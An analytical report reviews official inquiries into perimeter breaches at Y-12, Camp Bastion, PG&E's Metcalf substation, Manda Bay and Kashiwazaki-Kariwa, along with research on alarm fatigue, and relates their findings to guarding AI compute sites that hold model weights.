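# What Inquiries into High-Security Break-ins Keep Finding, and What Applies to AI Compute Sites

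## How a guarded perimeter is meant to work, and the inquiries compared

Nuclear plants, military bases and large electrical substations depend on fences, sensors, cameras and guards, arranged so that someone can stop an intruder before they do serious harm. When this arrangement fails badly enough, an official body often investigates. Since 2012 such inquiries have covered a uranium store in Tennessee, two overseas airfields, a Californian substation and a Japanese nuclear power station. They found many of the same failures: staff explained alarms away, cameras and detectors stayed out of order for months, and guards mistook intruders for workmen or petty thieves.

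The same findings may matter for AI compute sites, the data centers that train or run advanced AI models and hold their weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. A thief there would be after data, which is easier to carry off than uranium. But the site still has a fence, doors, cameras and guards, and the thinking behind those comes from older kinds of site.

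### One intruder, two fences

Security engineers usually divide physical protection into detection, delay and response. Assessment comes between detection and response, and means finding out what caused an alarm, by checking a camera or sending someone to look. The example of a man trying to reach a building behind a double fence at night shows how these fit together.

The ground an intruder has to cross is deliberately kept bare. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide for nuclear sites, describes an "isolation zone" that covers the space between the two fences and 6.1 metres (20 feet) beyond each fence, clear of anything that could hide a person. The guide also divides the perimeter into segments, normally no longer than 100 metres, so that the operator knows where to look when an alarm goes off.

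When an intruder cuts the outer fence, a vibration sensor on the mesh sets off an alarm. He then steps into a microwave beam between a transmitter and a receiver, and his body changes the energy reaching the receiver, which sets off a second alarm. The two sensors work on different principles so that an intruder has to defeat both at once. The guide's design goal is to detect anyone weighing 35 kilograms or more who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls through, and its test standard is a 90 percent probability of detection at 95 percent confidence.

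A tone sounds in the alarm station and a screen shows which sensor tripped and where. The operator must then assess the alarm, possibly in very little time. An intruder running at the guide's reference speed of 5 metres a second crosses a 6.1-metre strip in just over a second, so a live camera picture may show only gravel. (A crawler, at about 3 centimetres a second, would need more than three minutes.) The guide therefore recommends video that stores frames from before, during and after the alarm. Without a usable picture, somebody has to look in person. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, a short public explainer, lists officers in guard towers and officers sent to the zone as the alternatives to video. It adds that a good assessment also tells the guards how many intruders there are, where they are and what weapons they carry.

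The operator sees a man with bolt cutters and calls the response force. By now he has reached the inner fence, and he still has to get past it, an open yard and a locked steel door. The time this takes him is the delay. The response time runs from the alarm to the arrival of people able to stop him. If they arrive before he has finished, engineers call it interruption. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a set of American defence criteria for electronic security systems, similarly requires security forces to respond in less time than an intruder needs to damage or compromise what they are guarding.

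If the operator never looks, this sequence stops at the second alarm. The sensors have registered a disturbance, but nobody at the site knows that a man is between the fences, so he is effectively undetected. Intruders can try to cause this deliberately. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns of "alarm stacking", in which someone sets off many alarms in a short period, and expects sites to still be able to assess alarms when this happens.

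Delay depends on detection in a similar way. Suppose the steel door takes ten minutes to cut through. If the operator spots the man as he starts, the guards have ten minutes to reach him. If nobody notices until he is inside, they have none. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military design handbook, makes the same point that an intruder can eventually get through any barrier if nobody detects him, so only the delay remaining after detection matters. A patrol can detect him instead of a sensor, but only if it passes often enough. A guard who passes every half hour gives useful protection to a door that takes an hour to break, but very little to one that takes ten minutes.

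### Harmless alarms and stopgaps

Most alarms on a working perimeter are not caused by intruders. A nuisance alarm occurs when something harmless, such as a fox crossing a microwave beam, sets off a working sensor. A false alarm comes from a fault in the equipment, such as a corroded connector. To reduce nuisance alarms, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests keeping grass under 10 centimetres, draining standing water that the wind can ripple, and removing food that attracts animals. False alarms require a technician to repair the equipment.

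In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a false alarm as one "generated without an apparent cause", which would also cover an alarm set off by a fox that left before anyone looked. Control-room logs can be even looser. Pacific Gas and Electric's *2014 Internal Electric Incident Review* (2014), an account of a burglary at the utility's Metcalf substation in California, quotes an operator who attributed an alarm in the construction yard to "material shifting" and closed it as a "False Alarm". Shifting material would have made it a nuisance alarm, but thieves broke into that yard the same night and quite possibly set it off.

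The draft guide sets a design goal of no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. A four-kilometre perimeter divided into 100-metre zones has forty of them, so a site that only just met the goal could produce eighty harmless alarms a day, or one every eighteen minutes. The operator has to treat each alarm as possibly real, and may work there for years without seeing one that is.

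A compensatory measure is a temporary substitute for broken security equipment. For example, if the sensor covering one stretch of fence fails, a supervisor posts a guard there until a technician repairs it. In a guide, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says such measures should be in place as soon as possible and should detect intruders at least as well as the equipment did when it worked. That standard is hard for a guard to meet because, according to the same guide, people watching a single spot begin to lose their alertness after about twenty minutes.

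### The cases and their investigators

Y-12, in Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences there and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, opened an inquiry within days. In his report, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), he blamed "multiple system failures on several levels".

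Camp Bastion was a British-run base in Helmand, Afghanistan, next to the American Camp Leatherneck. On the night of 14 September 2012, fifteen Taliban fighters in US Army uniforms came through its eastern fence unseen, killed two Americans and destroyed six Harrier jets. Two American generals, William Garrett and Thomas Murray, investigated for U.S. Central Command and found that two Marine generals had failed to take adequate measures to protect their forces. The head of the Marine Corps recommended relieving the two generals they had faulted (Anderson 2013, *Following investigation Marine Corps to relieve two general officers for Camp Bastion*).

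According to U.S. Central Command (2013), its commander ordered that investigation in May 2013, eight months after the attack, and it covered only American accountability, although the British were responsible for guarding the fence. Members of Parliament examined Britain's role. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral Evidence* (2013) records them questioning defence officials that December, and their eventual report accused military chiefs of complacency, according to The Independent.

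Two of the inquiries cover incidents at PG&E's Metcalf substation. On 16 April 2013, someone cut six fiber-optic lines nearby, and one or more gunmen then fired on the transformers, causing more than $15 million in damage but no power cut. The public version of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) is only a few pages long. It measures PG&E's conduct against utility rules, finds no violation, and contains little about how well the security worked. On the night of 26 August 2014, thieves cut the fence and took $38,651 worth of tools. PG&E investigated this break-in itself and was fairly critical of its own training and supervision. Utility Dive reported that a fine followed.

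Manda Bay is a Kenyan naval base with an airfield that American forces share. On 5 January 2020, thirty to forty fighters from the Somali group al-Shabaab attacked it, killing three Americans and destroying six US aircraft. The U.S. Africa Command's *Consolidated Summary of Approved Findings, Recommendations and Action* (2020) describes a culture of complacency at every level of command. The U.S. Army's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021) upholds most of this, but attributes the distorted picture of the threat more to poor analysis of intelligence than to complacency.

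Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear power station on Japan's west coast, differs from the other cases in that its detection equipment failed but there was no known outside intruder. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported in its *Overview of the Partial Loss of Nuclear Material Protective Equipment Function* (2021) that detectors had malfunctioned at multiple locations from January 2018 onward. By February 2021 there were fifteen such locations, and inspectors found that the substitute measures at ten of them had been inadequate for more than thirty days. In April 2021, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority issued a corrective order barring TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. The order stood until December 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. TEPCO's study of the causes, *Summary of the Improvement Action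 Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021), also covers an employee who used a colleague's ID card to reach the main control room in September 2020.

The investigators stood at very different distances from the people they were judging, and the sites differed in how much warning they had.

| Case | What sensors or guards registered | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, 2012 | Several alarms | Watchdog of the department that owns the site |
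| Camp Bastion, 2012 | Nothing; the nearest tower was empty and the next was about 250 metres away | The American regional command; separately, British MPs |
| Metcalf, 2013 | A fence alarm at 1:37 a.m. | State utilities regulator |
| Metcalf, 2014 | Repeated fence alarms over 41 minutes | The owner |
| Manda Bay, 2020 | No sight of the attackers' approach, which thick vegetation hid | The American regional command, then an Army general from outside it |
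| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2018 to 2021 | Unreliable: detectors out of order | The operator, with an outside review committee, and the national regulator |

### Five recurring failures

Five patterns come up again and again in these documents:

- Staff discount alarms, as the Metcalf operator did in 2014 by clearing one fence alarm after another when the camera showed no activity.
- Broken equipment stays broken while a stopgap stands in for it, and at Y-12 a camera covering the place where the trespassers got in had been out of service for about six months.
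- Managers run security down to save money and rely on reassuring reports about the result; at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the maintenance contractor halved its team from six people to three after the plant cut back its contract.
- Guards and commanders take intruders for harmless people, as at Camp Bastion, where they put earlier holes in the fence down to scrap-metal thieves.
- The response builds too slowly, and at Manda Bay the attackers had the airfield to themselves for nearly twenty minutes.

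Investigators reported all five only at Y-12. At Camp Bastion, Garrett and Murray list wire, a ditch, a fence, guard towers and a camera balloon, but no alarm on the fence, so nobody there can have ignored one. After the 2014 burglary at Metcalf, PG&E found that all the security equipment had worked as designed, which makes broken sensors a poor explanation. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had no outside intruder to respond to, so its inquiries offer no evidence about response speed.

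## The Y-12 break-in of 2012

The trespassers at Y-12 reached the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a half-billion-dollar vault that stores enough uranium for more than 10,000 nuclear bombs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees the site. In 2012 it paid one private contractor, B&W Y-12, to run the plant and maintain its alarms and cameras, and another, WSI Oak Ridge, to supply the guards. Planned security spending at Y-12 that year was about $150 million.

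The three people who broke in were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old Catholic nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They were protesting against nuclear weapons. Between them they carried two sets of bolt cutters, three hammers, six cans of spray paint, flowers, bread and a Bible.

### From the ridge to the wall

An agent of the inspector general described the intruders' route in a court affidavit, which Huotari (2012) summarised in *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms*. They came from the north in the dark, crossed a boundary fence with "No Trespassing" signs, climbed a partly wooded hill to another boundary fence on the ridge, and then walked about 600 metres. On the way they crossed a road that employees often use, which passes within about 150 yards of the vault.

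At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on 12 September 2012, transcribed in *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman explained that the ridge fence had no sensors. Detection began at the first of three fences around the vault. This is probably why Friedman, the inspector general, counted three fences while the judges who later heard the protesters' appeal counted four.

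The protesters cut the mesh of the first of the three inner fences, pried it open and crawled through, and alarms began to go off. They severed alarm wires as they cut the second fence, then cut the third. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Rice later said they had never really expected to get past the first fence, which they assumed was electrified. At the vault they painted slogans, hung banners, splashed human blood on the wall and struck a corner of the building with their hammers.

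Guards responded to the banging around 4:30 a.m. Kirk Garland arrived first, alone in a patrol vehicle. The protesters offered him bread and read him a prepared message. A supervisor then arrived and took control of the scene. After that, a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area and sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles to search for other intruders. Agents from the inspector general's office arrested the protesters.

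It isn't clear how long all this took. Friedman and Poneman told the committee that the timings were classified. The Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility* says that more than two hours passed before guards apprehended the three, but doesn't make clear when that period began. Poneman said that if the system had worked, guards would have arrived within one or two minutes of the sensors going off.

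The protesters did about $8,000 of damage, and the government shut the site for 15 days, according to the appeal judgment in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Michael R. Walli*. The shutdown cost about $2.9 million, mostly in wages for people who could not do their normal work. The judges overturned the protesters' sabotage convictions because cutting fences and hanging banners had not impaired the country's ability to wage war or defend itself.

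### What the guards did with the alarms

The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off at the vault, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. Two officers already there had a chance to assess the alarms, but both missed the intruders.

One was at a post inside the vault, beside where the protesters came in. He checked the zone with a remote-controlled pan-tilt-zoom camera. Two of the protesters were already through the outermost of the three fences and were cutting the next one. The camera showed them, but he did not notice.

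NNSA rules required fixed cameras for this job and allowed swivelling cameras only if they were locked in position, partly because an intruder might watch a camera move and stay out of its view. Guard-force officials told investigators they had thought any camera was acceptable. The camera showed the protesters anyway, so breaking the rule probably mattered less than failing to notice them, although two people might have been easier to spot in a familiar, unmoving view.

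Meanwhile another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave a somewhat different account in *Guard scapegoated in Y-12 security debacle*, citing unnamed sources. It reported that the guard in the nearest tower had no working camera and learned that anyone was there only when he heard hammering. Both accounts could be true if they concern different guards. If they concern the same guard, Friedman's is safer to rely on because his staff interviewed security personnel and alarm station operators.

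Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. They told investigators that workers often turned up outside the vault at night without warning. NNSA questioned this after reading a draft of the findings, so Friedman's staff went to the plant shift superintendent's office. Officials there confirmed that roofers, utility repairers and fire personnel worked early in the morning, but said that both contractors helped approve such work in advance. Friedman wrote that he could not reconcile the two accounts. Under either account, a call to the superintendent's office could have settled whether a crew was due that night, but Friedman mentions no such call.

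Accounts of Garland's conduct also conflict. In Friedman's version, Garland, the first officer to arrive, stayed in his vehicle briefly, taking a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators he did not notice the protesters until they walked up and "surrendered". He did not draw his weapon or guard it from being grabbed, and he let the protesters wander and take things out of their backpacks. When the supervisor arrived and asked for cover while putting on protective gear, Garland looked away at other parts of the site.

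Garland told Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, that he knew what was going on when he got there, called for backup and gave orders that the protesters obeyed. He was alone with them for three to five minutes and saw no reason to pull a gun on them, mainly because of their age. He said he had never received training at Y-12 in handling demonstrators. WSI fired him on 10 August.

The two versions differ on whether he understood the situation when he drove up, but agree that he did not treat the three as dangerous. They were not dangerous, but he had no way of knowing what was in the backpacks or whether anyone else had come through the fences. Other guards might have made the opposite mistake. Friedman told the committee that sharpshooters on the guard force had said they might have shot the protesters if they had had a clear view.

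Supervisors used cell phones to dispatch both the first and second responders, although the rules made an encrypted radio system the main channel. Radio would have let the other guards listen in and left a recording. Friedman thought the lack of a complete record may have made it harder for managers to work out what had happened.

### Cameras that nobody hurried to repair

B&W left the fixed camera at the break-in point broken for six months. It had ranked cameras as "security significant", one step below "critical", so repairs could wait. The Pantex Plant in Texas, another NNSA weapons site, ranked its cameras as critical.

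A higher ranking might not have ensured a quick repair. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 told investigators that the limit there was five to ten days. The investigators found no rule to support this, and the official later acknowledged that the repair times were goals. NNSA headquarters officials said that similar sites repaired critical equipment in less than 24 hours, but Friedman did not verify this because he was working quickly.

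The repairs seem to have been easy. Glenn Podonsky, the Energy Department's chief of health, safety and security, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that his inspectors had found two cameras out. One took 24 hours to fix, and the other only needed someone to flip a circuit breaker. Friedman suspected that a closer look would show more than a tripped breaker, but said he could not be sure. Nobody at the hearing clearly established which of the two had been out for six months.

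Another fault had gone unnoticed because staff testing security equipment checked only that each device was sending a feed. One of the equipment's other features was broken, and neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff could say for how long. Friedman does not name the feature, presumably for security reasons, but he says that if it had been working, it would probably have led to the protesters' detection as soon as they entered the zone around the vault.

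Guards coming on shift did not receive a list of broken equipment, so they often learned that something had failed only when they tried to use it to check an alarm. Contractor and federal managers did receive a daily report of all degraded equipment, but they never worked out whether the outages together left some part of the site badly exposed. For example, a broken camera may be tolerable if guards often walk past the spot it covers, but much less so if someone has just cut the patrols. In written answers printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), NNSA's deputy head, Neile Miller, confirmed that the team choosing compensatory measures assessed each fault separately and did not consider the wider effect.

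Federal officials at the site told Friedman they could not make the contractor hurry because NNSA's system of contractor governance gave them no grounds to step in as long as the contractor had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place. At Y-12 a compensatory measure could simply mean sending an officer to look when an alarm went off and the camera was dead, which nobody did promptly on 28 July. The Project on Government Oversight alleged that the extra patrols meant to cover for the dead cameras were not taking place.

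### Money, patrols and good marks

B&W's maintenance workers had to keep the existing equipment running while they finished installing an $85 million set of security improvements. Officials said staffing had not increased to cover the extra work. The repair backlog grew as a result. So the shortage that mattered was of technicians' time, which can happen even at a site with a large security budget. Friedman told Congress he was not suggesting that it had given Y-12 too little money overall.

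Two other decisions had made the vault easier to reach. In one, NNSA dropped a plan, before the vault was finished in 2008, for an additional barrier around it like those in other parts of the protected area. One official told investigators that dropping it was reasonable because the building itself was so strong, while others said the reason was cost. Friedman does not settle which explanation was right, but he thought the barrier would have slowed the protesters down and might have stopped them.

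In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. WSI stopped its nightly interior patrols, reduced its roving patrols and announced plans to cut 70 jobs, which it cancelled after the break-in. Contractor officials blamed financial pressure for the loss of patrols. NNSA headquarters said the reductions mainly reflected changes in the size and layout of the site and better technology. The technology explanation looks weak, given how many cameras were waiting for repair.

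None of this showed up in Y-12's ratings. NNSA rated B&W's security work "excellent" for fiscal year 2011, which contributed to an incentive fee of $51 million, according to Representative Loretta Sanchez in the House Armed Services Committee hearing on 13 September. NNSA based its ratings on the federal site office's quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

NNSA defended itself by citing a May 2012 departmental assessment that found a high probability that the systems in place would detect intruders. Friedman did not dispute this, but noted that the assessors had looked only at the alarm system. The break-in tends to support both points, since the alarms did detect the protesters but this made little difference to the outcome.

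The House Energy and Commerce Committee heard that inspectors had found similar problems before. Podonsky's office had inspected Y-12 in 2008 and reported serious weaknesses. He said managers dealt with them in 2009, but he believed conditions deteriorated again over the next two years. Thomas D'Agostino, the head of NNSA, said his agency had confirmed that every finding was closed, including those about cameras. Members also quoted a *Washington Post* story about a classified 2010 inspection report, which apparently described broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. Poneman declined to discuss it in public.

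This history makes it hard to blame the department's failures on ignorance. Mark Gaffigan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the committee that the department was good at finding problems and planning corrections but kept failing to sustain the corrections. In one small example from Friedman's inquiry, a camera that technicians repaired after the break-in failed again within days.

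On 10 August NNSA gave B&W 30 days to show why it should keep its contract. Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 considering what information to release from show cause response* (2012) quotes the agency's letter, which described "an inappropriate Y-12 cultural mindset". NNSA also put WSI under B&W, making one company responsible for both the equipment and the guards. Six senior contractor managers retired or lost their posts, and Poneman said five members of the guard force had been fired, demoted or suspended. Representative Michael Turner complained that, as far as he could tell, only Garland had been fired. Brigadier General Sandra Finan began a separate review of NNSA's oversight. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* covers its later investigation of a compromised knowledge test for the guards.

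Friedman made eight recommendations, and NNSA agreed to all of them. He recommended that NNSA make sure all critical equipment at Y-12 works, and improve guidance on repair priorities and on how guards should use cameras and radios. On management, he recommended that NNSA check that it funds security adequately, review contractors' performance in depth, test the accuracy of what contractors report, clarify the local federal office's authority, keep headquarters fully informed, and share the lessons with other sites.

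### Which single repair would have stopped them sooner

If only one thing at Y-12 could have been fixed before 28 July, the best candidate would have been the broken feature that the tests had missed. Friedman thought that if it had been working, it would probably have exposed the protesters right after they entered the zone, and at least one security officer told him that guards would have detected them before they cut the innermost fence. The protesters would still have had chain-link to cut. The real timings are classified, but cutting a hole big enough to crawl through probably takes longer than the minute or two in which guards were supposed to arrive.

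There are two reasons for doubt. First, the officer with the swivelling camera had the protesters on his screen and missed them, so a better picture would have helped only if it caught his attention. The broken feature may have been meant to do that, perhaps by automatically replaying the seconds around an alarm, but this is a guess. Second, the guards would have had to move quickly once they knew. Garland's slow start is little evidence of whether they would have, because guards thought then that the protesters were a maintenance crew.

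Repairing the fixed camera would probably have helped too, though less certainly. The officer would have had a steady view of the right stretch of fence without having to steer another camera towards it, but he would still have had to notice two people on the screen.

Adding the missing barrier would mainly have kept the protesters outside longer, unless bolt cutters could not get through it. Nobody knew they were there until the hammering, so they had all the time they needed to get through the three existing fences. Restoring the patrols might have worked, but only if one happened to pass at the right time. Better conduct by Garland would have made the arrests safer, but the protesters had already reached the vault when he arrived.

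The simplest remedy would have been for the officer who silenced the alarm to look outside first. He was on duty at the vault while people were cutting through the fences around it, although Friedman does not say what he would have seen. Friedman told Congress that the guards had become "numb" to a huge number of false alarms, many of them caused by squirrels and other animals, and Sanchez put the rate at hundreds a day. If that, rather than laziness, is why the officer did not look, telling him to be more careful might not have worked for long, and the alarm system needed repair most.

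The faults also made one another worse. With the fixed camera not working, the site relied more on the officers at the vault to find out what had caused an alarm. Those officers were used to harmless alarms and often did not know which equipment was broken until they tried to use it. They also had an innocent explanation for the hammering when it started, because crews did work there before dawn. Managers could see most of these problems in their daily reports, but the site office believed it had no reason to intervene as long as each broken device had a compensatory measure on file.

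## Alarms that staff learn to ignore

Guards at Y-12 heard so many harmless alarms that an officer who silenced one without looking outside was very unlikely to miss a real intrusion. After thousands of alarms that meant nothing, it is fairly sensible to conclude that the next one means nothing either, but ignoring it can be ruinous for the site.

### One real alarm in 192,000

Suppose a site has 50 nuisance alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years, and its sensors detect 95 percent of intruders. Fifty a day is not unusually bad. A perimeter with 50 zones would produce that many if each zone just met the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) design goal of no more than one nuisance alarm per day, not counting false alarms from faulty equipment. Over ten years, the operators would receive about 182,600 nuisance alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 192,000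 would be real.

An operator who dismissed every alarm without checking it would be right 99.9995 percent of the time. If five people shared the shifts, each would hear about 36,500 alarms in ten years, and only one of the five would be on duty during the intrusion.

If a look at the camera takes 45 seconds, though, checking every alarm for ten years takes only about 2,300 hours, or a little over one person's working year. Most owners of a uranium store would gladly commit that time for a good chance of spotting the one intruder. For the operators, however, it means more than half an hour a day looking at empty gravel, usually with other work waiting.

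Better detection does little to change these odds. The table varies the two sensor figures and still assumes one intrusion in ten years.

| Nuisance alarms a day | Intruders detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 1 in 192,000 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 in 183,000 |
| 25 | 80% | 1 in 114,000 |
| 5 | 95% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 3,800 |

Even if the whole site had only one nuisance alarm a day, which would be an excellent result, operators would still see thousands of harmless alarms for each real one. Cutting nuisance alarms saves a lot of work, but it probably can't make operators expect an intruder when an alarm sounds.

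### How people treat unreliable alarms

Psychologists call the loss of trust that follows repeated false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested it on 138 students, who worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. The students tended to match their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter. Someone who responded to a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell true from false would miss about three-quarters of the true ones. If only one alarm in 192,000 were true, someone following the same pattern would respond to almost none, although that rate is far outside the range the experiment covered.

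Some evidence suggests that frequent false alarms don't always make people miss real ones. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers to play junior analysts at a company whose software flagged suspicious logins, such as one person logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. The typical participant caught about 85 percent of the real alarms in both groups. People in the 86 percent group took about 40 percent longer and, instead of ignoring alarms, escalated many more harmless ones. One of them said they did this to avoid missing a threat.

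This result deserves only limited weight. The participants had to give a verdict on every alarm, had nothing else to do, and finished within an hour. The average detection rate was lower in the 86 percent group, at 69 percent against 78 percent, and with only 51 usable participants the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Layman and Roden also cite an earlier email experiment in which detection fell, but only when 99 percent of the messages were harmless.

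People seem especially likely to miss a target when targets are extremely rare. *Human Factors in Security*, by Speed, Woo and colleagues, describes a test at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear security. Student interns each searched 1,000 images for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts. For some interns, half the images contained a target, but for 13 others only the last one did, after about two and a half hours of searching. Just one of the 13 found it. The researchers call this the prevalence effect, in which people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering "no".

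The same laboratory then ran a test closer to a guard's job, described in *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021). Viewers watched simulated videos of a fence, in which birds, weather and animals caused the nuisance alarms. As attacks became rarer, viewers again leaned towards answering "no threat". Only 12 people took part, none of them recruited as security professionals, and the researchers admitted that they had made the attackers too easy to spot. They also said that the pattern of results on the final image of the letter test had surprised them. The direction of the effect looks fairly solid, but its size at a real alarm station is close to guesswork.

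Airport screening offers a rough comparison. According to Speed and colleagues, about one in 200,000 bags that US screeners checked in 2018 contained a gun, which is nearly the same as the rate in the fence example. They add that when laboratory researchers made targets as rare as about one in 1,300, people found fewer than 27 percent of them.

An operator can also miss an intruder because they are busy with other alarms. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) models alarms as a queue. If each alarm takes 45 seconds to assess, one operator can handle at most 1,920 a day, and waiting time grows very quickly as the number of alarms approaches that limit. Making the simulated sensors more sensitive also produced more false and nuisance alarms. At first, the added sensitivity improved the guards' chance of reaching an intruder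 in time. With a single operator, that chance eventually fell to zero because the operator could no longer clear the queue. It fell sooner when the model included a delay of 10 or 20 seconds for lost trust in the alarms. Teams of three or more operators could keep up with the queue.

Most of the model's input values, including the trust delays, are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little. Still, the model helps separate the problem of staff disbelieving alarms from the problem of alarms queuing up. Fifty alarms a day would take up little of one operator's time, so at such a site disbelief is the main worry. The queue could matter more in a rainstorm, or when an intruder sets off alarms on purpose.

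### Ten alarms at Metcalf

The August 2014 burglary at PG&E's Metcalf substation, sixteen months after the shooting there, began in a construction yard next door, outside the substation's security perimeter. A separate company watched the yard through its own camera system, which was not linked to PG&E's alarms. The camera system raised alarms at 22:10, 22:12 and 22:52. An operator at PG&E's Security Control Center, which monitors many sites remotely, phoned the guards at Metcalf, who confirmed that they were there but took no further action. The two sides later disagreed about whether the operator had asked the guards to do anything. PG&E could not determine which account was right, partly because of how the center's phone lines were set up.

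The camera company's operator attributed the activity in the yard to shifting material and logged the alarm as false. Another yard alarm, at 23:49, was also logged as false.

At 02:02 an alarm came in from the fence at the Metcalf substation. The control-center operator checked the camera, saw no activity and cleared the alarm by 02:04. The operator then dealt with alarms from other places until 02:18, when the same part of the fence set off another one. The operator looked, saw nothing and cleared it. More followed, and at 02:41 the operator looked again with the same result. PG&E's chronology lists ten alarms from that fence zone over 41 minutes. Nobody asked a guard to check the fence in person. At 06:00 a construction foreman arriving for work saw the hole in the fence.

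PG&E concluded that all the security equipment at the substation had worked as designed. The fence sensors detected the thieves, the alarms reached the control center and the cameras reacted, so buying more of the same equipment would have done little good. Working "as designed" was a fairly low standard, however. PG&E said in the same review that a lack of regular servicing and cleaning had degraded the cameras' pictures, and it was also dark.

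Unlike the Y-12 officer, the Metcalf operator did not ignore the alarms, and checked the camera picture at least three times. The operator's mistake was to treat an empty picture as evidence that nobody was at the fence, when thieves can easily step out of view or get through a hole before anyone looks. The operator should also have given more weight to the repetition. In the fifty-zone example, where each zone has one nuisance alarm a day, an alarm has about a 3 percent chance of being followed by another from the same zone within 41 minutes, and about a one in 2,500 chance of being followed by two. Wind and failing sensors also cause bursts of alarms, so repeated alarms at Metcalf were less unusual than in this example, but ten in a row surely warranted a phone call.

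PG&E blamed inadequate training and supervision. It found no record at the control center that operators had been trained for their duties, and one operator on shift was at lunch during the alarms. It also described a very heavy workload, much of it from perimeter equipment and caused directly by poor maintenance. The published version blacks out the key words, but they most likely refer to false or nuisance alarms. If so, the operator had learned from experience to expect such alarms, and training would have had to counter that expectation.

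Software could have made the pattern easier to see. Speed and colleagues interviewed experienced alarm operators, who said they needed to know where each alarm was and what kind of sensor had tripped. The researchers concluded that the operators really wanted to know whether the alarms formed a path towards something worth protecting. Rain sets off sensors more or less at random and an animal wanders, but a thief usually heads for a target. A list of separate alarms for operators to clear hides this difference. PG&E had recognised in 2010 that its control center needed software to combine and rank its alarms. It was due to test vendors' products in September 2014, the month after the burglary.

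### A new alarm system at Y-12

Replacing an alarm system can increase false alarms. Y-12 spent more than $50 million installing a system called Argus, finishing in 2013. *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (DOE/IG-0944), a 2015 audit by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, found that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when Argus replaced the old system. Argus was more sensitive, but Y-12 had connected it to the old sensors and wiring cabinets because it lacked the budget for new ones. Operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made them less efficient.

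The switch to Argus seems to have begun around December 2011, and managers took steps to reduce the alarms only after the break-in of July 2012. So the guards on duty that night may well have been using a system that had recently begun producing more alarms, though the auditors do not make this connection.

The auditors also analysed 27 months of alarm data, from May 2012 to July 2014, and found that false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 percent of the total on average. Intruders can have caused almost none of the remaining alarms, because Y-12 had only one known break-in during those months. The auditors do not say what did cause them, but authorised people opening alarmed doors and staff testing sensors are plausible explanations. If so, the audit used a narrower definition of a nuisance alarm than this report does.

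The 35 percent figure also does not show how many alarms the operators faced. Thirty-five harmless alarms out of 100 and 350 out of 1,000 both come to 35 percent, but the second is a much harder shift. The figure does not measure how often operators failed to look, either. It is also an average over 27 months, so the first year could have been much worse than the second. The absolute size of the 25 percent rise is unknown too, because the auditors do not publish the number it started from.

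False alarms are difficult to count. Under the NRC's loose definition, an alarm set off by an intruder counts as false if the operator fails to see the intruder on camera. The ten fence alarms at Metcalf would have counted as false until the foreman found the hole, and they would have stayed in the statistics as false alarms if the thieves had left no trace.

Argus's site maps also showed parking lots and other clutter, and the names of locations had changed, so operators took longer to work out where an alarm was. Staff had listed almost 200 problems by October 2011, 36 of them critical, but the project's managers postponed fixing them until after the switch and asked security officials not to raise them at daily meetings. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General recommended repairing or replacing every component that contributed to high alarm rates, and NNSA agreed. A team of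 experts estimated that meeting all of Y-12's remaining security needs, including a full version of Argus, would cost about $300 million, though NNSA said the true cost was unknown.

### Quieter alarms and missed intruders

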